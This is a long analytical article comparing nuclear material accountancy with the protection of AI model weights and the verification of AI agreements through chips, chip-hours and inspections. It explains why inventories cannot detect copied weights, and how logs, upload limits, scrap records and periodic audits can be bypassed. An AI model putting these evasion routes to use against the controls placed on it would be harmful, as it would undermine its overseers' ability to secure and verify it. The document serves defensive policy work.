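Damage from the bombing would make the measurement harder but not necessarily useless. If a tenth of the uranium had leaked into rubble and inspectors could measure that part only to within 25%, the accuracy the IAEA expects for a waste store, the error would be about 6.6 kg of uranium-235. By the 3.3σ rule, they could still reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg, slightly less than one significant quantity. If a fifth had leaked, they could no longer reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity.

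Inspectors would also have to measure Iran's low enriched uranium. Otherwise, Iran could take some of the 60% material and replace it by enriching more uranium at a plant the inspectors had not seen. The amount of 60% material would still match the records, but the low enriched uranium used as feed would be missing.

Some of the knowledge the IAEA has lost about Iran cannot be recovered this way. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the agency had also monitored Iran's production of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Iran later restricted this monitoring, and in June 2022 it had the agency's cameras and other equipment removed. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it "will not be possible to restore" continuity of knowledge in these areas.

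Inspectors have a book figure for the 60% uranium from June 2025 and can calculate how much enrichment could have added or removed. They don't know how many centrifuges Iran's workshops have made since the monitoring stopped, so even if they counted every machine that Iran showed them, they would have no reliable total to compare with the count.

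## Why model weights have no material balance

No measurement or calculation can establish how many copies of an AI model's weights should exist. A company that holds the weights will therefore always have the problem that inspectors now face with Iran's centrifuges.

A trillion weights stored at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Copies of this file have no material balance because their number is not conserved, although they otherwise resemble the fuel assemblies in a reactor pond. Each copy is a separate item with a name and a location, and staff can count copies without measurement error. Items like these are normally the easy case for accountancy.

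### The balance written out

Suppose the company treats its data centre as a material balance area and counts copies of the file. It starts the month with 20 copies. During the month its software makes 50 more for new servers and deletes 30, so the books show 40. The equivalent of the MUF equation is

difference = CB + R + K − D − CE

CB and CE are the numbers of copies at the beginning and end, R is the number received from outside, K is the number made inside, and D is the number deleted. If a site starts the month with 20 copies, receives none, makes 50 and deletes 30, and staff find 40 at the end, the difference is 20 + 0 + 50 − 30 − 40 = 0.

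This equation has no term for shipments. A plant's stock of plutonium falls by the amount it ships. A computer that sends a file to another data centre transmits a copy and keeps the original, so its stock stays the same unless someone also deletes one of the sender's copies.

Now suppose that an employee copies the file to a drive in his pocket and goes home. He has made one extra copy and taken it out of the building, and the two changes cancel. The books still show 40 copies and staff still find 40. The table compares this with a theft of plutonium, leaving out measurement error:

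| What happens | Plutonium store | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes anything | 0 kg | 0 copies |
| A thief takes 8 kg, or copies the file and takes the copy | 8 kg | 0 copies |
| He does the same ten times | 80 kg | 0 copies |
| He takes a container of 2 kg, or a server's drive with the file on it | 2 kg | 1 copy |
| Someone secretly makes a copy and leaves it in the building | Impossible | −1 copy |

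The last two rows show that counting copies can reveal a missing drive, or a spare copy that a careless engineer has left on the wrong server. But a thief who can read the file can copy it without taking the drive or leaving a spare copy behind.

Plutonium isn't strictly conserved either, but operators can calculate how much a reactor makes and how much decays in storage. Copying a file uses no raw material and almost no electricity, so no physical measurement of the data centre gives a value for K.

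The company knows K only from its own logs, and a log that does not record the theft will not record the extra copy either. Staff also cannot work K out from the final count, because they would then be setting K = CE + D − CB − R, which makes the difference zero whatever they find. Calculating waste by difference in a plutonium plant has the same defect.

### A test with no power

The chance of detecting a loss of M kilograms, which statisticians call the power of the test, is Φ(M/σ − z). When a thief copies a file, the loss from the stock is zero, so the formula becomes

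detection probability = Φ(0 − z) = false alarm probability

With a false alarm probability of 5%, better measurements make a great difference to one kind of theft and none to the other:

| σ for plutonium | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Chance of detecting a copied file |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | 6% | 5% |
| 27 kg | 9% | 5% |
| 2.54 kg | 93% | 5% |
| 1 kg | Over 99.9% | 5% |

The 5% in the last column holds only if the count of copies has some error. In practice a company could probably count its known copies perfectly, and it would then have no false alarms but also no chance of detecting the theft.

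The inventory test for model weights is slightly worse than the test for a large reprocessing plant (first row), and better instruments would not improve the test for weights.

If copying leaves the counted stock unchanged, every possible result of the count is as likely after a theft as without one, whether or not the measurement errors follow a bell curve. Suppose a security manager thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone has stolen the weights. After a perfect inventory, he should still think the chance is 1 in 50. Twelve monthly inventories would not change his estimate either, even if he combined them using Page's test or a running total, because none of the results contains information about whether a theft occurred.

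This argument covers only the stock. A company can still catch a thief who copies weights if a computer logs that someone read the file or a network monitor records a large transfer, but it has to record the act as it happens. If an administrator switches off the log for an hour, no later examination of the original file will show whether anyone copied it then. Inspectors who lose an hour of camera footage at a plutonium store can measure the plutonium again to check whether any is missing.

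### One complete copy is enough

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, so a thief who has 4 kg may need to steal more. For model weights, the equivalent is one complete copy. A second stolen copy gives the thief nothing new, since he can make as many as he likes from the first.

A thief who copies 10 gigabytes of a model's weights a day will have a terabyte after 100 days. Repeated small thefts of plutonium create a deficit that cumulative material unaccounted for (MUF) can reveal, but copying removes nothing from the original file, so the 100 daily balances still add up to zero.

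Copying weights out of a building increases the amount of data leaving it. According to Rinberg, who works on detecting weight theft, Anthropic has adopted upload limits because weights are very large. This control measures the outgoing flow, not the stock.

A file can also be in two places at once, so simultaneous inspections, which expose plutonium borrowed from another site, don't expose borrowed weights. If two data centres each declare 100 copies and one has only 96, it can copy four from the other before the visit, and both will then have 100 genuine copies.

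Someone can even take much of what makes a model valuable without copying its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from an existing model and trains a new model to imitate them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies accused six China-based AI firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A distilled model has different weights from the original, so an inspector could search every computer in the world for copies of the original file and still miss it.

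AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium that governments can keep from others, and that people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely. The first point concerns scarcity, which is separate from conservation. Natural uranium is fairly common, yet its accounts balance. The weights of an unreleased model may be scarcer than plutonium, because only one company has them, but they still have no material balance.

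### Deleting the last copy

The same difficulty arises if a company agrees to destroy a model. Suppose inspectors watch its staff erase all 40 known copies and then confirm that none of the 40 drives contains the file. If u is the number of copies the inspectors don't know about, the total has fallen from 40 + u to u, and the inspection gives them no information about u.

A state can hide plutonium from its accounts too, but its reactors limit how much it could have made. If they could have made at most 100 kg and the state hands over 95 kg, it can be hiding no more than 5 kg. Each kilogram handed over reduces what the state has left, whereas a company that erases 40 copies of a model's weights and keeps one can make another 40 the same afternoon.

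Copies of the weights need storage space, and storage devices are physical objects that an inspector can count. The inspector can also check that a particular device no longer holds the weights by filling it with random data and then reading all of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so if every byte comes back correctly, the device had no room left for the weights. The inspector has to know the device's true capacity and make sure that it isn't storing any of the data on another computer.

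This proves deletion for a single device. To prove that the model has been deleted, inspectors would have to find and fill every device that could ever have received a copy. A thief can bring his own drive, or send a terabyte out over a network without carrying anything through the gate. Inspectors can't infer a drive's contents from its presence or weight, because writing a file rearranges what is already on the drive. A list of storage devices gives a balance for the devices, but that balance can stay at zero while someone copies their contents.

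### What quantum mechanics forbids

Physics does make some information impossible to copy. Suppose a machine could copy either of two quantum states onto a blank one. Let c be the overlap between the two states, which is 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart and 1 if they are identical.

Before copying, the overlap between the two possible situations is c × 1, because the blank is the same in both. After copying, each situation contains two copies of its state, so the overlap is c × c. A process of this kind cannot change the overlap, so

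c = c²

This is true only if c is 0 or 1, so no machine can copy both of two states that partly overlap. Physicists call this the no-cloning theorem.

If weights consisted of partially overlapping quantum states, the no-cloning theorem would prevent a thief from taking a perfect copy and leaving the original unchanged, and an inventory might work. But practical models consist of ordinary bits. A computer has to be able to tell a 0 from a 1 reliably, so the states that represent them have effectively zero overlap, and the theorem allows copying.

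Converting the weights into overlapping quantum states would not solve the problem by itself. Training produces ordinary numbers, and anyone who kept a copy could prepare the quantum states again. The company would also need a quantum computer that could run the model without first turning the weights back into ordinary bits. No practical system does this for a large AI model.

### Hashes and registers

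A more practical proposal is to identify each file by its hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight almost certainly gives a different one. An inspector who recorded a file's hash last year can therefore check that the file is unchanged, and this check is much more exact than weighing a can of plutonium.

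However, every perfect copy has the same hash, so the hash can identify the file's contents but cannot show how many copies exist. It might help police recognise the weights on a seized computer, unless the thief had altered one of the trillion numbers, which would change the hash but barely affect the model.

A company could instead make small, different changes to each copy and record which server received which version. If investigators recovered a stolen copy, they could compare it with the register to find out where it came from. While the thief kept the copy hidden, though, an inventory would not detect the theft, because all 40 registered versions would still be in place.

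A register can sometimes make copying useless, as it does with digital currencies. Someone can copy the file that represents his coins, but other users accept a payment only if their shared ledger shows that he hasn't already spent them. The coins are valuable because other people follow the ledger. Model weights, however, will run on any suitable computer whether or not a register lists them, so a thief can ignore the register.

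The limits of registers may explain why proposals based on nuclear practice tend to list hardware. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. For the physical inventory listing, Krawec proposes a confidential list of the equipment in a data centre. Like Baker, Krawec is concerned here with objects an inspector can count.

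Krawec rates the feasibility of this list as low because no international body has the power to demand it. A body with that power could also demand a list of all copies of the weights. Its inspectors could check that every listed copy was there but could not show that the list was complete.

### Encryption and the custody of keys

Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone who lacks the key. It can also help with deletion, since destroying every copy of the key makes every encrypted copy of the weights unreadable, including copies nobody has found.

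The company then has to protect the key, which is also a file. A typical key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. It is about 31 billion times smaller than a terabyte of weights, and an employee could write it on a slip of paper as 64 characters. Upload limits that would delay theft of the weights for months would not delay theft of the key.

If the company splits the key between several people, a thief needs accomplices, as under the two-person rule. The company can also keep the key in a device that decrypts data without revealing it. Staff can count these physical devices and inspect their seals, but counting them will not reveal that someone has extracted a key. The company also has to decrypt the weights before the model can use them, and a thief with access to the decrypted weights doesn't need the key.

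Armed forces have had to account for secret keys much longer than AI companies have, and the United States Navy's experience shows how badly this can go wrong.

### The Walker spy ring

In October 1967 John Walker, a warrant officer at the Navy's submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, photocopied a secret document and pocketed the copy. The next day he offered his services to the Soviet embassy in Washington. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), the papers he brought included the following month's settings for an American encryption machine. Walker and the people he recruited sold secrets for nearly 18 years.

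According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Jerry Alfred Whitworth* (1988), an appeal judgment in the case of Walker's main accomplice, reading the Navy's messages required both the "logic", meaning the mathematical formula, and the keying material, which changed the machine's settings each day. The keying material came as cards, tapes or printed lists.

The Soviet Union seems to have obtained both the keys to one cipher machine, the KW-7, and information about how it worked within weeks of each other. Walker delivered a list of the keys in early January 1968. Later that month North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American spy ship carrying a KW-7, and apparently sent equipment or documents from the ship to Moscow. The Navy knew immediately that it had lost the machine because the ship was gone, but it still had the original keys, so none were missing.

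Jerry Whitworth, a radioman, joined Walker's ring in the mid-1970s. The Navy kept its keys under what the Ninth Circuit calls "rigid custodial standards", but Whitworth was the custodian on one supply ship. He photographed the material there and at several other posts. When the Soviets complained that one set of photographs was out of focus, he photographed the messages again from copies he had kept. A plutonium thief who ruined what he had stolen would have had to go back to the store and steal more.

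*John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reprints the abstract of a thesis on the Walker case by Laura Heath, a US Army major. Heath concluded that the Navy's auditing methods were "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying of classified materials". This is the zero-power argument applied to a real system. Heath also blamed cursory personnel checks and the large number of people with access to the keys.

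The Navy's key inventories very likely balanced throughout, because a list that someone has photographed still has all its pages and will pass any count. USNI News found no indication that counterintelligence officers knew of the ring before Walker's former wife, Barbara, went to the FBI in November 1984. The FBI arrested Walker the following May. Not all the thefts involved copying, however. Whitworth took a foot-high stack of documents from his last ship, and a check might have revealed the loss if any of them had been on an inventory.

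In anonymous letters to the FBI in 1984, Whitworth judged the chance of discovery extremely remote as long as he kept quiet. This was a reasonable estimate, because he had stolen copies and left the originals in place.

The best early warning came from intelligence about the Soviets. According to an internal National Security Agency (NSA) history released by the National Archives, the agency learned that the KGB had set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks. NSA officials reasoned that the KGB must already have recruited Americans with access to keys. A study led by David Boak, the agency's head of communications security, concluded that keys were highly vulnerable. The study was right about the type of theft, but the NSA had not yet heard of Walker and did not know which keys he had taken.

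In 1977 the United States began distributing some keys in a container that made copying harder to hide. Crypto Museum's *Canister* describes a welded plastic case holding a punched paper tape. A user could pull the tape out but not push it back in, and opening the case left visible damage. Anyone copying next week's key had to pull it out early, and the next user would see that the tape was out of place.

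The canister made copying leave a physical trace, which is what an inventory needs. But it no longer protected a key that staff had taken out for normal use. NATO instructions for one secure telephone gave staff up to 12 hours to destroy a used piece of tape if nobody was available to witness its immediate destruction, and warned that keys were most vulnerable to spies after they left the canister. An old key could still decrypt any messages that an enemy had recorded on the day it was in use. Walker claimed that he mostly sold old key lists, which the Navy guarded much less carefully, but few commentators believe him.

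### Counting vials of living organisms

Laboratories that store dangerous pathogens have a similar problem, because organisms can multiply. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) considered how laboratories should account for agents that the US government regulates as possible weapons. It pointed out that a single microorganism can be enough to start a new culture, which can grow to a large volume within hours or a day. If a cell divides every half hour, it has about a million descendants after ten hours.

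A thief therefore needs only a trace from one vial, which leaves the number of vials unchanged. Weighing the vials would hardly help. Suppose someone takes a thousandth of a vial's contents, and the laboratory can measure those contents to within 5%. M/σ is then 0.02, and a test with a 5% false alarm probability has a 5.2% chance of detecting the theft. Copying a file removes nothing, so for model weights the chance of detection is exactly 5%, the same as the false alarm probability.

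The committee concluded that counting vials or measuring quantities of living organisms gave a false sense of security. It recommended that laboratories record which agents they have, where they keep them, who has access and when, and what the agents are for. It thought quantities were still worth recording for shipments between laboratories.

American regulators still use counting. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* lets inspectors have any or all archived containers opened for a vial-by-vial count. The programme revised its *Inventory Guidance* in September 2022, partly to strengthen accountability for material. Counting can still expose poor records or the theft of a whole vial. The committee objects to treating a correct count as evidence that nobody has taken a sample.

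The government's list also includes toxins, which cannot reproduce. The committee kept the requirement to record their amounts. A laboratory that is missing half its toxin has a deficit to investigate, and a thief cannot grow more from what was stolen.

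## What can still be counted or controlled around an AI model

Copying a model's weights takes almost no resources, but training the model and running it for many users takes chips, electricity, buildings and staff. Inspectors can keep accounts of some of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), compares such resources by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. The table adds what inspectors could learn from a balance of each.

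| Resource | What a balance could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Chips missing from a declared site | Some chips may never enter the accounts |
| Chip-hours | A large undeclared training run or service | Inspectors must estimate how many the declared work needed |
| Electricity | A large load that nobody has explained | Electricity has many other uses |
| Cooling water | Very little | Some data centres use hardly any |
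| Training data and algorithms | Nothing, if a thief copies them | The originals stay in place |
| Staff | A team whose work does not fit the declarations | People also work on other things |

Chips are the best candidate for counting or control because they are fairly specialised and large numbers of them are hard to hide. Counting chip-hours (one chip available for one hour) then shows how much work those chips could have done.

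### A balance of chips

An AI chip resembles a fuel assembly more than a weights file. It is in one place at a time, nobody can duplicate it without a chip factory, and removing it leaves an empty slot. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 9,500 chips, receives 1,200, ships 300 to another site and scraps 400. Its books show 10,000. If staff find only 9,960, 40 chips are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the difference.

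Scrap is the easiest entry to falsify. A company that wanted to remove 40 chips could record 440 failures instead of 400, and the difference between its records and its physical count would still be zero, just as when a plutonium plant overstates its waste. Inspectors can prevent this by asking to see the failed chips and reading their serial numbers.

Inspectors don't need to examine every working chip. The IAEA's sampling formula, n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), applies to chips as well as cans. If the company has replaced 500 of its 10,000 chips with dummies, a random sample of 46 has a 90% chance of including at least one. If it has replaced only 100, inspectors need to sample 228 for the same chance. They also have to recognise a dummy, so they should run a test calculation on each sampled chip as well as read its label.

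Chips that never enter the accounts leave no deficit, just as Iraq's undeclared uranium left none. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report on a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Those chips could supply 70 million chip-hours a year. A researcher at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told AI Frontiers that US export officials have no reliable way to know where chips go after the first sale.

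Following every chip from the factory would close this gap, but it would be very expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says that manufacturers used to have employees watch a production run and account for every sealed crate on the way to the customer, and that this is hard to do with millions of chips.

### Locating chips from a distance

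A cheaper method is to send a chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The chip must also sign its reply with its own secret key, because otherwise another chip could reply in its place.

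*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that locating chips with timed signals is much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and suggests combining it with a central register of chips. The register would record where each chip should be, as a nuclear plant's books do for its material, and the timed signals would be used to check those entries.

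*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared timed signals with alternatives such as inspecting chips by video or having owners post them to an inspector. It judged timed signals the most robust and feasible option, provided that officials follow up suspicious results in person. The cost would be manageable but not trivial. CSET expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that its significant shortcomings have received too little attention. One organisation should also be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several changes of owner.

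Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little by itself. A chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Even perfect tracking would not solve this second problem, because timing a signal doesn't show who is using a chip or for what.

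### American rules and bills in 2026

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to track the location of advanced AI chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Lawmakers from both parties called for tighter controls in November, after a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips.

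The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose timed signals or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an owner who knows the date of a count can borrow chips to replace missing ones, as a state could borrow cans of plutonium.

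The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists simpler checks that officials may be able to introduce in about a year.

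In November, Congress was still negotiating whether to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were also pressing for the Remote Access Security Act, which Reuters reports would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The House had already passed that bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill covers remote use, which a chip inventory cannot track because a rented chip stays where it is.

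Rules already in force deal mainly with who may receive chips. Since 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau case by case instead of refusing them by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing by an independent American laboratory, checks on customers and safeguards against unauthorised remote use.

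In guidance issued on 31 May, the department confirmed that a licence requirement can depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. An official enforcing this rule needs to know who owns a chip as well as where it is. Data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence can keep using them until further notice, so even a perfect register would not yet get those chips removed.

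### The chip-hour budget

The number of chips at a site limits how much computing it can do. In a year, which has 8,760 hours, 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the company declares work that used 80 million, and meters show that chips sat idle for another 6 million. That leaves 87.6 − 80 − 6 = 1.6 million chip-hours unexplained, equivalent to 183 chips running all year or all 10,000 running for just under a week.

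Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Two thousand chips running for three months would use about 4.4 million chip-hours, which is more than the gap.

This balance works because the supply of chip-hours is known. Extra chip-hours require more chips, and idle ones cannot be saved for later. But a chip-hour leaves no stock to remeasure, so if an electricity meter fails for a month, inspectors cannot go back and measure how hard the chips worked.

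They can, however, check some of the work the company says it did. The company keeps its code, data and intermediate results, and a computer that both sides trust reruns a random sample of the steps. The results may differ slightly even when the company is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Baker and colleagues suggest running models with whole-number arithmetic, which would make it possible to repeat the steps exactly. They estimate that storing users' requests for such checks would add roughly 0.01% to the cost of processing them.

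### How much computing the declared work needed

The hardest figure to establish is the 80 million. Electricity meters can show that a chip was active, but not how much useful work it did. Depending on the task and the software, useful calculations may take up anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of a chip's theoretical capacity. Engineers call this share model FLOP utilisation. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.) One of the three methods in the RAND paper calculates the chip-hours that declared work can explain:

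chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the company declares work requiring 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations. This work accounts for 80 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but only 64 million at 50%.

| Utilisation the inspector assumes | Utilisation the company achieves | Result |
|---|---|---|
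| 40% | 40% | The account is correct |
| 40% | 50% | The company has 16 million chip-hours to use in secret |
| 50% | 40% | An honest company has an extra 16 million unexplained |
| 50% | 50% | The account is correct |

If the inspector assumes high utilisation, there is less room for cheating but there are more false alarms, the same trade-off as in setting an alarm threshold for plutonium. Baker and colleagues favour a high but achievable figure, and suggest helping honest companies reach it.

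In the second method, the inspector estimates the total number of operations from the chips' power consumption and limits how many of those operations can be repeated calculations, but the relationship between power and operations is complicated. In the third, the inspector checks whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared work. A company might be able to imitate the expected pattern while using fewer chips for that work.

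The uncertainty could easily be larger than the 1.6 million gap. If the inspector's estimate of the chip-hours needed for the declared work had a standard error of 5%, σ would be 4 million chip-hours. By the 3.3σ rule, the smallest undeclared use he could reliably detect would be about 13 million chip-hours, or 1,500 chips running all year. With a 5% false alarm probability, he would have a 29% chance of detecting the run that used 4.4 million. As at reprocessing plants, the minimum he could reliably detect grows with the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 chips and the same percentage error, it would be 132 million chip-hours.

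The account is even less useful against stolen weights. Making and storing a copy uses almost no AI chip-hours. Running a terabyte of weights might take twelve chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, or about 105,000 chip-hours a year. That is 0.12% of the example site's capacity, and a thief would probably run the model somewhere else. Baker and colleagues accept that small deployments could go undetected because their use of chips would fall within the sensors' margins of error.

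### Designs for international verification

A full agreement on AI would need more than a chip-hour balance. The RAND paper adapts the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations into four tasks for inspectors. They must check that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the task inspectors do worst, so excellent meters in declared data centres are of little use if nobody is looking for undeclared ones.

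Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six largely independent ways of carrying out these tasks:

| Method | How it works | Stated weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and record what they do | Existing versions may be hackable, and inspectors may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
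| Sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun part of the work | The technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations to the inspectors | A state may have a small, loyal team |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence through spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

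The three methods that rely on people could start soonest. Large AI projects tend to have hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. The company would regularly send staff to a building the inspectors control, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant.

The technical methods are further from use. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested confidential evaluations with Anthropic, using hardware designed to let someone run tests on a model without seeing its weights. But Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get round such methods until substantially more research and construction has been done.

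Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report, reach a similar conclusion about timing:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
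| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One scheme for regulating data centres would install verification hardware at each site and build a separate data centre that all parties had inspected, where they could run checks without revealing secrets. Weapons are much harder to verify, because armed forces move them around and do not want rivals to examine them.

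Both designs depend on states agreeing to intrusive checks. Krawec gives more weight to what people can do without that agreement, and rates the IAEA's open-source database as the easiest tool to transfer to AI. The agency's system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard the entries. Independent researchers could build a similar database without any government's permission.

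Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, under which companies would publish more about incidents and tests. Unlike a list of chips, these reports would not provide a balance. They could help inspectors notice a data centre missing from the declarations, but could not show that the declarations were complete.

### Limits on outgoing data

Upload limits, such as Anthropic's, slow down a thief who tries to send a copy of the weights out over the network. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one terabyte takes about 28 hours.

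| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1,000 megabytes a second | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |

A strict limit is practical because a model's ordinary output is small. A 1,000-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so 10 megabytes a second is enough for more than 1,600 such answers every second. The weights are about the size of 170 million such answers.

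The limit is useful only if someone reacts while the transfer is under way, so it works more like a radiation detector at a nuclear site's gate than like a stocktaking. If security staff review outgoing traffic every eight hours, they have three chances to stop a 28-hour transfer.

The same difference in size can help protect weights from foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose tests that return only a yes or no on whether a model complies with the rules. That answer is one bit, while a terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits.

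### Nuclear controls without a later inventory

An AI company can adopt several rules that nuclear plants use against insiders. It can require two people to approve any access to the weights, as a plant does before anyone opens a plutonium store. It can also separate duties, so that the engineer who asks for access cannot approve the request, and the people who approve it cannot edit the log. The log should be on a computer that none of them controls.

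Tamper-evident seals transfer less well to AI models. A broken seal on a server may show that someone opened the case, but a thief can copy the weights over the network without breaking the seal.

A plutonium plant backs up these controls with stocktaking. Suppose the controls stop 90% of thefts, and the annual stocktaking at the imaginary fuel plant detects 93% of the 8 kg losses that get past them. If the two are independent, only 0.7% of 8 kg thefts escape both. An AI company with equally good controls would miss 10% of thefts, because counting its copies afterwards would not detect them. To match the plutonium plant, its controls would have to stop 99.3% of thefts.

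The company also cannot measure the damage after a suspected breach the way a nuclear plant can by weighing its plutonium. Its evidence would have to come from outside the model file, for example from a colleague who reports the thief. It therefore makes sense for AI companies to devote to approvals and live monitoring some of the effort that a nuclear plant devotes to its inventory.

### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

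People who discuss an "IAEA for AI" often mean different things by it. Krawec observes that critics usually reject the whole organisation as a model, citing differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. Defenders mostly argue for particular tools, such as declarations, inspections and accounts of physical equipment, which can work even if the organisation would be a poor model.

The most serious objection is that a dangerous model may come to need less computing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent bottleneck. Smaller models are also becoming more useful. Chatham House expects people to circumvent any single point of control and recommends combining several.

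A chip-hour account would gradually stop working as training runs came to need fewer chip-hours. If a forbidden training run takes 4.4 million chip-hours today and the requirement halves every year, it will take 1.1 million in two years, less than the unexplained 1.6 million in the example. Critics of the IAEA dispute whether the significant quantity of plutonium should be 8 kg, but the amount needed for a bomb does not fall as algorithms improve. The equivalent figure for AI would need regular revision, and inspectors would eventually have to look for runs too small to measure.

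Baker and colleagues largely accept this. They think it is probably impossible to prevent violations indefinitely at a fixed level of computing or capability. They propose supervising the newest and largest systems instead, so that governments can prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap. If governments need more time, they could also limit the manufacture of AI chips, though at a high cost. The proposal does not cover small-scale uses, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even without a large deployment.

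Another objection is that AI development may spread out. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a pessimistic case in which developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and algorithms improve quickly. They still think verification is workable, but inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. More sites would require more measurements and provide more places to hide, which weakens any defence based on the size of today's data centres.

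The fact that chips have many uses is a less decisive objection, since most uranium also has peaceful uses and the IAEA still inspects it. The RAND paper suggests moving other work, such as scientific simulations, onto different processors, or having inspectors examine the code. But inspectors can find evidence of what someone has done to uranium by measuring its enrichment and collecting particles from a plant's walls, while a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks much the same as one that simulated the weather.

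During the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles made previously unrealistic agreements possible. Harack and colleagues cite one of these, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, to argue that governments should develop verification tools for AI before they need them. The example supports starting the research early, but the inspectors of 1987 were counting missiles, and the number needed for an attack was not falling each year.
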